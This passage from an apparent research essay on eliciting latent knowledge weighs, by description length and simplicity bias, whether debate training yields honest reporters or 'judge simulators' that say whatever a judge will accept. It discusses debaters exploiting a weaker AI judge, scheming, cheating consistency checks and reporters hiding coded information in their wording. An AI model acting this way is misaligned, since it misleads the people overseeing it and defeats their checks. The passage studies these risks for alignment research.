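| Deliberate liar | T + F | 10,300 | 1 to 2<sup>300</sup> |
| Judge simulator | V | 1,000 | 2<sup>9000</sup> to 1 |

On these figures, the honest reporter easily beats the liar but loses to the simulator by a much larger margin. Raising F to a million bits would make lying even less likely but wouldn't change the comparison with the simulator. So someone can accept the whole case against the liar and still expect training to produce dishonest answers.

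The simulator also has to avoid false claims that the judge could catch. V already lets it do this, because an accurate prediction of the judge's reaction takes the available evidence into account. In the bridge example, the simulator won't misquote the table of loads, because it predicts that the judge would check the table.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the simulator doesn't need to aim to look good to people. It uses "human simulator" for a reporter that works out the answer itself, much as a person would, instead of reading it from the predictor. Such a reporter fails on hard questions because its reasoning isn't good enough. The post adds that with perfect labels, working out the answer seems a simpler objective than predicting what people think, since predicting people's conclusions still requires reasoning as they do.

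This is a fair objection to the idea that a reporter would predict people explicitly when it has no model of them. It is weaker against the pointer argument, where the world model already does the human reasoning. For a debater, the distinction makes little difference to the answer. A debater that thinks about bridges as the judge does and one that predicts the judge's opinion will both miss the crosswind, and neither needs the extra machinery that lying requires.

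### Predicting a verdict instead of a label

Friedl and colleagues call the simulating policy an "evaluation simulator" because their results cover any mechanism that evaluates answers, whether or not it reduces to a human's assessment. A judge's verdict on a debate plausibly counts, although their formal model has no opponent. They also assume that the model and its evaluator describe the world with the same variables, so neither's concepts need translating. Training could therefore produce a simulator even if honest translation were simple. But their results don't use description length, so the claim that a simulator is likely still depends on something like the pointer argument.

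The simulator's job is harder with verdicts than with labels. It can predict a label and repeat it as its answer, but a verdict only identifies the winner. To use verdicts, a debater has to consider possible statements, predict how the judge would rule after each, and choose the most promising. "Choose the statement most likely to win" is a short rule, so it adds little to the policy's description, but following it can take a lot of computation. If there are 20 plausible statements at each turn and six turns remain, the debate could continue in 64 million ways, so a real debater would have to estimate instead of checking them all. The simplicity prior doesn't penalize this computation, though a bias towards fast policies would.

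An honest debater needs to plan too. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that playing the debate game may require more model capacity than answering questions directly, even when people can judge the debates correctly. Any policy that competes seriously would need this extra capacity, so the requirement does not by itself favour honesty.

The verdict also depends on what the opponent says. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the debater, and no model can contain a full copy of itself alongside everything else it does. Christiano discusses a similar obstacle in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, where AI helpers as complex as the model gather the observations that people use to label its data. He suspects that the model could still simulate the labelling process by treating itself as a model of the helpers and working out how the game between them would end. The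 honest policy would then gain only "a modest constant edge", unless the helpers become so good that nothing can fool them. Self-play seems to allow the same shortcut, since a debater can predict its opponent by considering what it would say itself on the other side.

The pointer is only short if the world model already contains the judge. A model trained on large amounts of human writing has probably learned a lot about human judges, but it may know less about the habits of a particular AI judge. If learning those habits took 12,000 bits, a simulator with a 1,000-bit pointer would need 13,000 bits in all, more than the honest reporter's 10,000 in Christiano's example. But a model has many opportunities to learn them during debate training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes work by Wells and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning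 with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Exploiting a judge may take only a few tricks that happen to work, so this is weaker evidence that debaters learn to predict the judge's reaction to every statement.

The honest debater also has to learn something about the judge. Suppose its rule is "say whichever true thing the judge will find most persuasive". Without the word "true", this is the judge simulator's rule. The honest debater therefore needs everything the simulator needs, plus a way to check each statement against its world model. This makes its policy longer than the simulator's, just as the liar's policy was longer than the honest reporter's.

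The size of this difference depends on what the check adds. If the simulator can choose its words using only its model of the judge, the check may add the whole of T, the map between the honest debater's world model and the judge's language. If both debaters already need most of T to discuss the evidence, the check might add only a few bits. The honest debater could even be shorter if it can win with a much cruder model of the judge, relying on true statements to hold up under cross-examination.

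## Whether training prefers short descriptions

The case for honesty and the case for the judge simulator both convert a difference in description length into odds, with each bit of difference doubling the odds in favour of the policy with the shorter description. This requires a language for measuring the lengths and a training process that favours policies with short descriptions in that language.

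### Lengths depend on the language

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two universal programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that a programmer can write an interpreter for V in U, so any V program also runs in U with the interpreter attached. A programmer can likewise write an interpreter for U in V, and c is roughly the length of the longer interpreter. A constant of that size hardly matters for an object whose shortest description takes billions of bits.

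The choice of description language can change which of two policies is shorter. In Christiano's illustration, the final step takes 10,000 bits for the honest reporter and 1,000 bits for the simulator. Suppose c, the most that switching languages can change a description's length, is 8,000 bits, or about a thousand characters of code. In another language, the honest step could then take anything from 2,000 to 18,000 bits, and the simulating step anything from almost nothing to 9,000. The simulating step, 9,000 bits shorter in the original language, could be 7,000 bits longer in the new one. The invariance theorem guarantees that c exists, but nobody knows its value for the "language" of a neural network.

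Measuring description length in practice requires choosing a language. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits of program a language model needs to perform a task well. The measure is independent of the language up to a constant, and the paper uses Python without counting the length of its libraries. A program can therefore call a library function by name but must write out any other function. If a library had a "report what you believe" command, honesty would add only a few characters to the program.

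A language can't give every policy a short description, because at most 2<sup>k</sup> policies can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes this point for predictors in general. But this limit does little to stop a language from giving one policy a shorter description than a particular rival.

To be useful, the claim that training favours simple policies must use an independent measure of simplicity and be supported by experiments showing that training favours policies that are simple by that measure. Calling a policy simple if training tends to produce it would avoid the need to choose a language, but the claim would then be true by definition and give no reason to expect honesty. *Scheming AIs* warns against this kind of "trivial simplicity".

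### Simplicity bias in small networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function the network can compute is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> such lists, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. They set the untrained network's parameters at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each setting produced. Their main measure of complexity, based on Lempel-Ziv compression, is low when the list of answers is repetitive. All the functions that came up often had low complexity. By extrapolating from the observed frequencies, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

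They explain the pattern with a general bound on the probability that random parameters produce a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2<sup>−aK̃(f) + b</sup>

Here K̃ is a practical estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound resembles the simplicity prior but is weaker, because it prevents complex functions from being common but some simple functions may still be rare. The constant a also changes how much each bit of complexity affects the odds. If a were 0.5 and two policies were both exactly at the bound, a ten-bit gap would give odds of 32 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1.

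These results didn't show whether the bias explains the performance of trained networks, because researchers couldn't easily change its strength. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, used a type of network in which a wider spread of initial parameters weakens the bias. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the training answers, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with a strong bias made far fewer test errors than networks with a weak one when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was complex.

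The strongly biased networks most often learned functions simpler than the correct one. Such a bias would favour the judge simulator over the honest reporter if the simulator were simpler and both fitted the training data.

Mingard and colleagues also explain why the strength of the bias matters. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>. If the probability of each one falls as 2<sup>−K</sup>, simple functions as a group are about as likely as complex ones. If it falls only as 2<sup>−0.8K</sup>, a particular 100-bit function is 2<sup>40</sup> times less likely than a particular 50-bit one, but 100-bit functions as a group are 2<sup>10</sup> times more likely. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times more probable than average, but random parameters mostly produced complex functions.

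The same arithmetic applies to a dispute about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's report discusses the argument that schemers can have many different goals, so there are more possible schemers than models with benign motives. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this reasoning. A count alone is indeed a poor guide to training, since giving equal weight to every function that fits the training data would imply that trained models do no better than chance on test data. Counts matter when combined with description lengths, as they did for the many possible liars, but a policy with a description 9,000 bits longer would need 2<sup>9000</sup> variants of that length to make up the difference.

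Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained larger networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small colour photographs. Networks with a weaker simplicity bias made more errors on new images. For the digits, they measured complexity by estimating how densely the boundaries between a network's categories are packed. This evidence is less direct because the networks were too large for the full calculation used on the seven-input functions.

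All of these tasks are very different from debate. A function with 128 yes-or-no answers never needs much more than 128 bits to describe, so a gap close to 9,000 bits is impossible. The complexity measures also describe a network's answers, while the arguments about honesty concern the length of the rule that produces them. An honest reporter and a judge simulator would give mostly the same answers in equally fluent English, so measuring how well their answers compress would barely distinguish them. The networks also learned from labelled examples, without an opponent or a judge. Mingard and colleagues suggest that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably owes much to biases of the training algorithm beyond the bias they studied.

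### Simplicity as volume

Another way to measure a policy's simplicity is to estimate, by random sampling, what share of all parameter settings produces it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports an exact count for a network with a single artificial neuron. The network has eight parameters of three bits each, and the researchers tried all 2<sup>24</sup> (about 17 million) possible settings and counted how often each function appeared. A function that many settings produce has a large volume.

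For a larger example, suppose a network stores each parameter in 8 bits, so each can take 256 values. Policy A works only if 100 particular parameters each take one exact value, while the remaining parameters can be anything. Policy B leaves three of those 100 parameters free. The shares of parameter space they fill are

A: 2<sup>−800</sup>

B: 2<sup>−776</sup>

Policy B fills 2<sup>24</sup> (about 17 million) times as much space, which gives it the same advantage as a description 24 bits shorter. By the same calculation, a 9,000-bit gap between the honest reporter and the simulator corresponds to 1,125 extra parameters that must take exact values, at 8 bits each.

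Volume also counts every way of implementing a policy. If 1,024 non-overlapping arrangements of parameters, each with the same volume, all produced honest reporting, its total volume would be 1,024 times that of a single arrangement, a gain of ten bits. A policy can therefore have a large volume because there are many ways to implement it, even if its shortest description is not especially short.

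*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates volumes for real networks, including Pythia 31M, a small language model. Scherlis and Belrose put the chance that randomly drawn parameters would behave almost exactly like the trained model at about 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. That is about 1.2 billion bits, so a 9,000-bit gap between two policies would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the total.

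They also trained two image classifiers, one normally and the other with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. The second generalised worse and filled less volume. The volumes differed even when they measured them on training images that both classifiers handled the same way. This is encouraging for studying debaters, since an honest reporter and a judge simulator can also behave identically during training.

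However, the method is far too imprecise to compare those two policies. Scherlis and Belrose say their simplest estimator usually gives volumes that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude, while a 9,000-bit gap is only about 2,700 orders of magnitude. Choosing better directions to sample improves the estimates, but they don't know how close the improved estimates are to the true volumes. Yuan and colleagues' finding that honest answers occupy a larger region is about a model's internal activations, so it doesn't measure volume in parameter space.

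Volume predicts what training will produce only if gradient descent tends to land in large regions because they are large. Experimental results on this conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that one group drew random networks until they found some that fitted up to 32 training examples, and these generalised worse than trained networks. Another group, using far more data, found that typical networks fitting the data often generalised about as well as trained ones.

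To reconcile the results, Pakman and colleagues studied networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, most of which could take only two values, on images of digits and clothing. They estimated the accuracy on new images of a typical network that fits all 30, 300 or 600 training examples, and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew, so the training algorithm seems to add a substantial bias of its own when there is little data.

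It is hard to say which of these cases debate training resembles. A developer may run millions of debates, but if the judge rules correctly in all of them, the data won't distinguish the honest reporter from the judge simulator.

Pakman and colleagues add that whether a solution "generalises well" depends on both the training set and what researchers test it on. A judge simulator generalises perfectly if the test is whether it predicts new verdicts. Evidence that networks tend to generalise well therefore favours honesty only if the test is whether their answers are correct.

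### How data can outweigh simplicity

The simplicity prior compares policies that fit the training data equally well. When one fits better, its advantage grows with every example. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the policy with the lowest total cost:

total cost = L + N × d

The total description length is L + Nd, where L is the length of the policy in bits, N is the number of training examples, and d is the average number of extra bits needed to correct the policy's predictions on each example. Suppose one policy is 1,000 bits shorter than another but needs 0.1 more bits of correction per example. The shorter policy has the smaller total for fewer than 10,000 examples, and the longer policy has the smaller total beyond that.

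They tested the model by training networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, while its shape was harder to learn but more reliable. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more. In another test, they added watermarks that took longer to memorise but predicted the labels better than shape did, and networks with enough data switched to the watermarks. Across the variations they tried, the model's predicted switching points and the observed ones had a correlation of 0.976.

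This is some of the best evidence that training behaves as though it favours shorter descriptions, partly because the measure of length came from separate experiments. Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was useful, and treated a feature as simple if networks learned it from few examples. This defines description length by the learning process itself, which avoids the arbitrary choice of a programming language. The result isn't trivially true, because they used these lengths to predict behaviour on different data.

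The watermark results suggest that a longer debate policy that predicts verdicts better will overtake honest reporting with enough training, even if honest reporting has the shorter description. But the evidence comes from small image classifiers, and Marty and colleagues note that real tasks involve many partly useful clues that a network can mix.

### Starting from a pretrained network

The networks in these experiments began with random parameters. A debater begins as a language model that has already learned to predict enormous amounts of human text, so the relevant length is the number of bits needed to turn that model into an honest reporter or a judge simulator. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define this as

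C(T<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = min { length(P) : program P, given the network θ, scores at least δ on task T }

For example, the task might be school mathematics and δ might be 70% accuracy. On a standard set of such problems, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A 4,358-bit program raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That is about 545 characters, less than half of the 10,000 bits in Christiano's illustration. The best they got from a randomly initialised version of the smaller Olmo3-7B was 1.1%.

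The shortest useful programs mostly consisted of a prompt with a few examples, compressed with the help of the model itself. A word to which the model assigns probability p takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so likely words take few bits, and ten words with a probability of 1/64 each would take 60. The instruction to report one's beliefs and the instruction to say whatever the judge will accept each fit into about ten words. If each instruction produced the policy it describes, the descriptions of the two policies might differ in length by a few dozen bits instead of thousands, and either could be shorter.

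Further training can shorten these lengths again. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After the extra training that turns the model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Some of this drop may come from training on similar problems, but it still suggests that the length of the description needed for honest reporting depends heavily on what developers do before debate training starts.

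All of these figures are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. Comparing the upper limits for two policies therefore doesn't show which policy can be written as the shorter program. If researchers found a 500-bit program for honest reporting and a 300-bit program for simulating the judge, a better search might still find a 200-bit program for honest reporting.

### An honest character, or a prediction of people

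Pretraining gives a reason for optimism about honesty. To predict text, a model has to imitate many kinds of writer, including careful experts who report what they know and swindlers who don't. If it already represents an honest character, debate training may only need to select that character, which takes far fewer bits than building an honest policy from nothing. Nardo's point that a character's traits are easy to adjust once the character exists supports this, as does the fact that assistants often answer well despite learning from the ratings of fallible people. If the honest character starts out sufficiently more likely than the alternatives, a few bad verdicts won't displace it.

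The honest character's initial lead protects it better against a judge's random mistakes than against consistent ones. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates, but a judge who always accepts the same kind of false answer rewards the simulator every time. Correct verdicts reward both policies equally, so the honest character depends on its initial lead.

A model that imitates an honest character may also be limited to what that character knows. In the crosswind example, an honest engineer would find nothing wrong and sincerely call the bridge safe. A model that imitates this engineer gives the same answer as the judge simulator, even if its own world model represents the collapse. Human text has many examples of people reporting their own beliefs, but it can hardly contain examples of someone reporting a fact that no person could work out.

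An optimist can reply that a character isn't limited to what one person knows. A model playing a chemist can draw on chemistry from thousands of documents, and an assistant character is openly an AI, so honesty for that character could include reporting things people don't know. This is plausible for facts scattered across human writing, but less clear for facts the model has worked out in terms no person uses.

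Pretraining also gives a reason to expect the simulator. It trains a model to predict what people will write, so a debater already has most of the abilities it needs to predict the judge's reaction. Pretraining doesn't directly reward a model for reporting the contents of its own world model.

Pretraining doesn't exactly match simulating a judge, though. It rewards a model for predicting what a document's author wrote next, while a judge simulator also has to choose its statements by their predicted effect on a particular judge.

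Researchers could adapt Marty and colleagues' method to compare the two policies in a given pretrained model. They could take questions that a weak judge often gets wrong, train one copy of the model on the correct answers and another on the judge's answers, and see which copy learns from fewer examples. They would need to know the correct answers, so the comparison could cover the overloaded cable example but not the crosswind one.

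## Whether translating beliefs costs more than modelling the judge

In 2021, Christiano gave two accounts of the judge simulator that seem to conflict. In the first, the simulator reuses the model of people already in the world model, which makes it 9,000 bits shorter than the honest reporter in Christiano's illustration. In the second, written with colleagues later that year, the honest reporter looks shorter because it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the AI system's model, while the simulator has to specify a whole model of how people reason.

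### Where the model of people sits

The two accounts make different assumptions about the predictor, the part of the system that works out what will happen. A predictor that has to forecast human behaviour already contains a model of people, and Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with it will almost inevitably reuse that model. A predictor of protein shapes doesn't need to model people, so a reporter that simulated them would need its own model of them.

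Christiano and colleagues focus on simulators that learn their own model of people because they expect these to be harder to prevent. Developers might find a way to keep the reporter from using the predictor's knowledge of people, but the reporter could still learn to model people by itself, and this might take fewer bits than honest translation.

Whether honest translation takes more bits than simulating the judge depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. In the table below, translation takes 10,000 bits if the concepts are close and a million if they are far apart. Simulating the judge takes 1,000 bits if the predictor already models people and 100,000 if it doesn't. All four figures are illustrative.

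| | Predictor already models people | Simulator brings its own model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts close to ours | Simulator shorter by 9,000 bits | Honest reporter shorter by 90,000 bits |
| Concepts far from ours | Simulator shorter by 999,000 bits | Simulator shorter by 900,000 bits |

On these figures, honest reporting is simpler than simulating the judge only if the debater's concepts are close to the judge's and the simulator has no existing model of people to use. Of the three cases where the simulator is simpler, the one with the 9,000-bit gap is the least certain, because an honest reporter might reuse the predictor's knowledge of how people use words. A debater that began as a language model belongs in the left-hand column, since it has already learned to predict what people write, so its chance of being honest depends heavily on how close its concepts are to the judge's.

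### Penalties on length and running time

Developers can add a penalty to the training score so that, among reporters that answer the training questions equally well, training favours the one with the lowest penalty. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that should be higher for the simulator than for an honest reporter, but found a counterexample to each.

The obvious way to favour honesty is to penalise complexity, for example by keeping the reporter's parameters small. Developers could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. An honest reporter would then have to translate only a few concepts, while a simulator would still need most of the human model, because a person's conclusion about the diamond depends on their beliefs about cameras and robbers.

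The human model has a fixed size, but the translation can grow with the predictor. A predictor might describe the room as solid objects, molecules, atoms or fields, and each more detailed description needs more rules to connect its variables to the word "diamond". Christiano and colleagues concede that the descriptions in this example can't keep getting more detailed forever, because the physical world is only so complex.

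A more exact example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they explain the numbers with a short list of objects, such as one that has a size of five and moves diagonally. An honest reporter needs the exact pattern of cells behind each object, while a reporter that simulates the people needs their rules for how objects behave. For an object of five cells, the pattern is short. If an object filled a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, its pattern could take up to a million bits to describe, but the people's rule might still be "moves sideways at speed 2". The pattern would take that many bits only if it had no regularities that allowed a shorter description.

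Christiano and colleagues don't expect AI systems to differ from people mainly by using deeper physics. They also imagine a system that makes forecasts about society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy differences, where the system's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than ours, and may not be recognisable as concepts.

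A penalty on running time looks more promising. A simulator has to reason through the human model, starting from the video, to answer even one question. An honest reporter could look up the answer in what the predictor has already worked out. Better predictors work out more in advance, so the honest reporter's advantage could grow.

However, looking things up in a predictor with ten trillion variables may be slow too. If the training questions are easy to reason through in human terms, the simulator's running time stays fixed, and a large enough predictor makes the honest reporter slower than the simulator. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter could decipher something like an encrypted message. Developers would need questions whose answers are hard to infer from the video but easy to look up in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such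 a set of questions exists, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

Christiano has also suggested that an honest reporter may never need much more computation than the predictor, provided that "knowledge" covers only what the predictor uses to make good predictions. This limit would keep honest reporting feasible, but honest reporting would not necessarily take less computation than modelling the judge. A reporter that needs a thousandth of the predictor's computation will still need more than a human model of fixed size once the predictor is large enough.

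### Penalties on what the reporter reads

A simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while an honest reporter can use values the predictor computes earlier. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads. They could also penalize the reporter's own computation, so that it can't reduce its penalty by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

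Suppose a robber uses a fake screen to hide the theft of the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, since that determines what viewers will believe.

In other cases, what viewers will believe is settled before the truth is. Suppose a robber rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it has determined either the truth or what viewers will believe can answer "safe" early. It is penalised less than a reporter that waits for the truth, so training may favour it.

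An honest reporter translates the variables of one particular predictor. It might find the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a rule that would produce gibberish with a different predictor. A simulator reads only the video and the planned actions, so it works with many predictors, and developers could penalise it for that. But to avoid the penalty, a simulator could store a description of the right predictor and output nonsense when paired with any other. The description makes the simulator longer, though not by much if the predictor applies a few simple laws to a huge number of atoms. Such a predictor may also be one of the hardest to translate.

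### Checking answers against one another

A simulator tries to give a convincing answer to each question separately, so its answers to many questions may not fit together. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber. A harmless-looking pattern of memory access raises the chance of camera tampering to 49%. People notice the pattern but don't understand it, and they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

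The predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe on video. The simulator has to explain the reassuring videos in human terms, in which tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations. It gives each about a 25% chance but almost no chance of both together, although two independent events with those chances would coincide about 6% of the time. The honest reporter gives tampering a 49% chance, a successful defence a 1% chance, and both together about 0.5%, which is consistent with independence. Developers could treat the simulator's departure from independence as suspicious and penalise it.

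A dishonest reporter could learn to pass this check by starting from the simulated answers, finding pairs that would seem suspiciously related, and shifting them the other way. To choose the direction, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor many times would reveal this but take a lot of computation. A smaller model, perhaps only twice the size of the human model, might reveal the same errors with less computation, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger.

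Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might make honesty much easier to compute than cheating. Their hope resembles a result in complexity theory that a weak judge can verify far more by questioning two witnesses in separate rooms than by questioning one, because neither witness knows what the other was asked. They note that two cooperating witnesses who can't communicate also let the judge verify much more than two competing ones do, so consistency checks could do things that debate can't.

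The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, received 197 further proposals in a contest and reviewed them in *ELK prize results*. Some proposals would reward a reporter for answers that vary with the state of the world even when the video stays the same, as an honest reporter's do and a simulator's don't.

A reporter can earn this reward by working out, as a person would, which situations could explain the video, and then describing one of them at random. It uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines which situation it picks. The predictor's state is different when someone has stolen the diamond, so the answer may be different too, but that difference is not evidence of a theft. If simulation is much simpler than translation, simulation with a random seed will also be simpler than translation.

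Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter only if its answers help another AI system with some task. The Alignment Research Center replied that the two systems could develop a code. The reporter might hide information in its choice of words, or in claims about things people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Developers can strip out variations in wording and require the claims to be consistent. The centre awarded prizes to proposals that could be beaten only by a more elaborate code, because it considered it a substantial extra assumption that such a code exists.

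The penalties may still be useful together, since they fail under different conditions. Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as unsafe if any reported tampering. This requires only one honest reporter. It would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

### Making honesty pay for itself

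Christiano's earlier proposal assumes that the world model contains people, who know how to use words. An honest model therefore describes the use of language twice, once in its model of people and again in its rules for translating its beliefs. The proposal is meant to make the honest model simpler by using the modelled people to avoid this duplication.

The model gives two answers to each question, an honest one and a prediction of what people would say. Training specifies the model in two stages. The first stage specifies the final steps that produce the answers, which take 10,000 bits for the honest answer and 1,000 for the prediction. It also specifies half of an N-bit world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. The second stage specifies the rest of the world model, allowing only versions in which the two answers agree on a set of easy questions.

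This restriction saves bits. If one in 1,024 candidates passes a test, picking out a particular candidate from those that pass takes ten fewer bits than picking it out from all of them. Christiano supposes that only one in 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible models of people uses language correctly, so requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. The total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits

This equals the length of the judge simulator, so the honest answer adds no net length. But the proposal can do no more than remove the simulator's advantage. A model can always make its two answers agree by using the honest step for both, so agreement can't save more than the honest step's 10,000 bits.

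Even the tie holds only if a randomly chosen model of people is no more likely to use language correctly than a randomly chosen set of translation rules. If one in 2<sup>4,000</sup> models of people used language correctly, agreement would save only 4,000 bits, leaving the honest model 6,000 bits longer than the simulator.

To break the tie, Christiano would add harder questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but more careful, AI-assisted labellers get right. A model that simulates ordinary labellers would then fail on some of the training data. Simulating the careful labellers might take 2,000 bits, for a total of N + 2,000, so the honest model would be 1,000 bits shorter. Christiano admitted that this result needs some heroic assumptions, including that the careful process is harder to simulate.

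Ordinary training is unlikely to find this saving by itself. A short program could in principle use the same trick, but every time it answered a question, it would have to search for a model of people that produces agreement. Christiano's proposal moves the search into training, so developers would have to build that training deliberately.

### How a dishonest model could claim the same discount

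In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger looks for dishonest models that could beat this scheme. Putting a condition on the second stage saves bits, but the condition doesn't have to be an honest one. A dishonest model could instead require its world model to be logically consistent, which also saves bits by narrowing the candidates.

An honest model could impose both conditions, but their savings might overlap. Suppose consistency alone rules out many of the models of people that misuse words, and this accounts for 3,000 of the 10,000 bits that agreement would save by itself. Requiring agreement as well then saves only another 7,000 bits, so the savings no longer make up for the extra bits that honesty requires.

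Hubinger considers another condition even more damaging. A dishonest model could include a requirement that part of each training example be predictable from the rest. Only an accurate world model can satisfy this, and such a model already includes a great deal about language. The condition therefore makes the dishonest model much simpler to specify and leaves little or nothing for the requirement of honest answers to add.

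This works because the scheme checks the condition on the training data. Hubinger tries checking it on all possible inputs instead. People don't understand every possible input, so the scheme can require agreement only on the ones they do understand. A model can then satisfy the requirement by describing people who understand nothing, a problem Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". The answers then don't have to agree on any question, so the requirement rules out no models and saves no complexity. A less extreme version describes people who never get into situations that would be complicated to model, such as living for a million years.

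The calculation also leaves out any complexity added by dividing the model between the two stages at exactly the right place. Under some measures of simplicity, a network is simpler when it spreads its computation evenly over both stages, and an uneven division may add more complexity than it saves.

Hubinger regards the problem with training data as essentially fatal to the original scheme, and "rocks for brains" as essentially fatal to the revised one. The revised scheme might still work if developers could identify a large set of basic facts that people certainly understand without referring to the model of people, which Hubinger doesn't think would be very difficult. Still, these objections show that the total of N + 1,000 bits comes from comparing honesty with only one dishonest model, when training could select any model that benefits from the same rules.

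### If the model already shares our concepts

These constructions matter most if an AI system's concepts are unlike ours. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may already divide up the world much as people do. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) compares how language models and knowledge bases such as WikiData organise concepts. Across four families of models, bigger and better models organised concepts in a more human-like way. There is also evidence that some language models represent the truth of simple statements along a single internal direction. If an honest reporter could read its answers from such a direction, specifying the reporter might take few bits beyond those needed to locate the direction.

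This is a good reason to think that honest translation takes fewer than 10,000 bits for many everyday questions. It doesn't show that honest translation takes fewer bits than simulating the judge, because a language model also makes the judge easy to point to. If both pointers are short, small details of the network could decide which policy training finds.

An apparent internal marker for truth may also turn out to mark something else. Christiano and colleagues note that a search for a neuron that represents "there is a diamond" might find one that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest telling the two apart by how each relates to other neurons. On everyday questions that people answer correctly, the two neurons would behave the same way.

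Even if a model's concepts are generally similar to ours, translating its beliefs may also be complex where it matters most. In the crosswind example, a model may share our concepts of a bridge, a cable and a gust of wind but predict the collapse from patterns in a long simulation that nobody has named. To answer "unsafe", an honest reporter has to identify those patterns as a collapse, though it doesn't have to explain them.

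In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, John Hewitt describes work with Robert Geirhos and Been Kim on concepts that existing words may not capture. They freeze a language model and train only the numbers that represent one new word, so that it stands for a concept found in a set of examples. In an early experiment, they found what they call a "machine-only synonym", the English word "lack", which evidently had a meaning for the model that it doesn't have for people. This single example is only slight evidence of alien thinking, but it shows that a model can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, so fluent English doesn't guarantee shared concepts.

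The overlap may also shrink as models improve. Models learn human concepts from human text, but training on results rewards whatever concepts produce those results. Christiano and colleagues imagine a successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it only to make these predictions might take far fewer resources than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They think models may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities, but they are equally open to the possibility that models mostly use human concepts.

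Many machine-learning researchers would answer that a model trained to be honest early, while its concepts are still familiar, will stay honest. Each later change is small, so adjusting the translation should take fewer bits than switching to simulating the judge. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed training a series of reporters based on this idea.

The centre's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, a predictor that has always tracked moving objects might start to track individual cells as well. Even if the new method has little influence at first, an honest reporter needs a new set of translation rules for it, and simulating people may be shorter than adding those rules. The resulting reporter would be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and would simulate people for the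 rest. Developers who tested it on familiar subjects would find it honest.

### What a debate judge adds to each side

A debate judge hears arguments from both sides before deciding, which makes the judge harder to simulate than a person who only watches a video. But the simulator the Alignment Research Center has in mind already imitates people who have AI help, at the end of a long process in which AI systems help people train better AI systems. The centre accepts that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to favour, or might be right about everything, but it thinks either conclusion would need a new argument.

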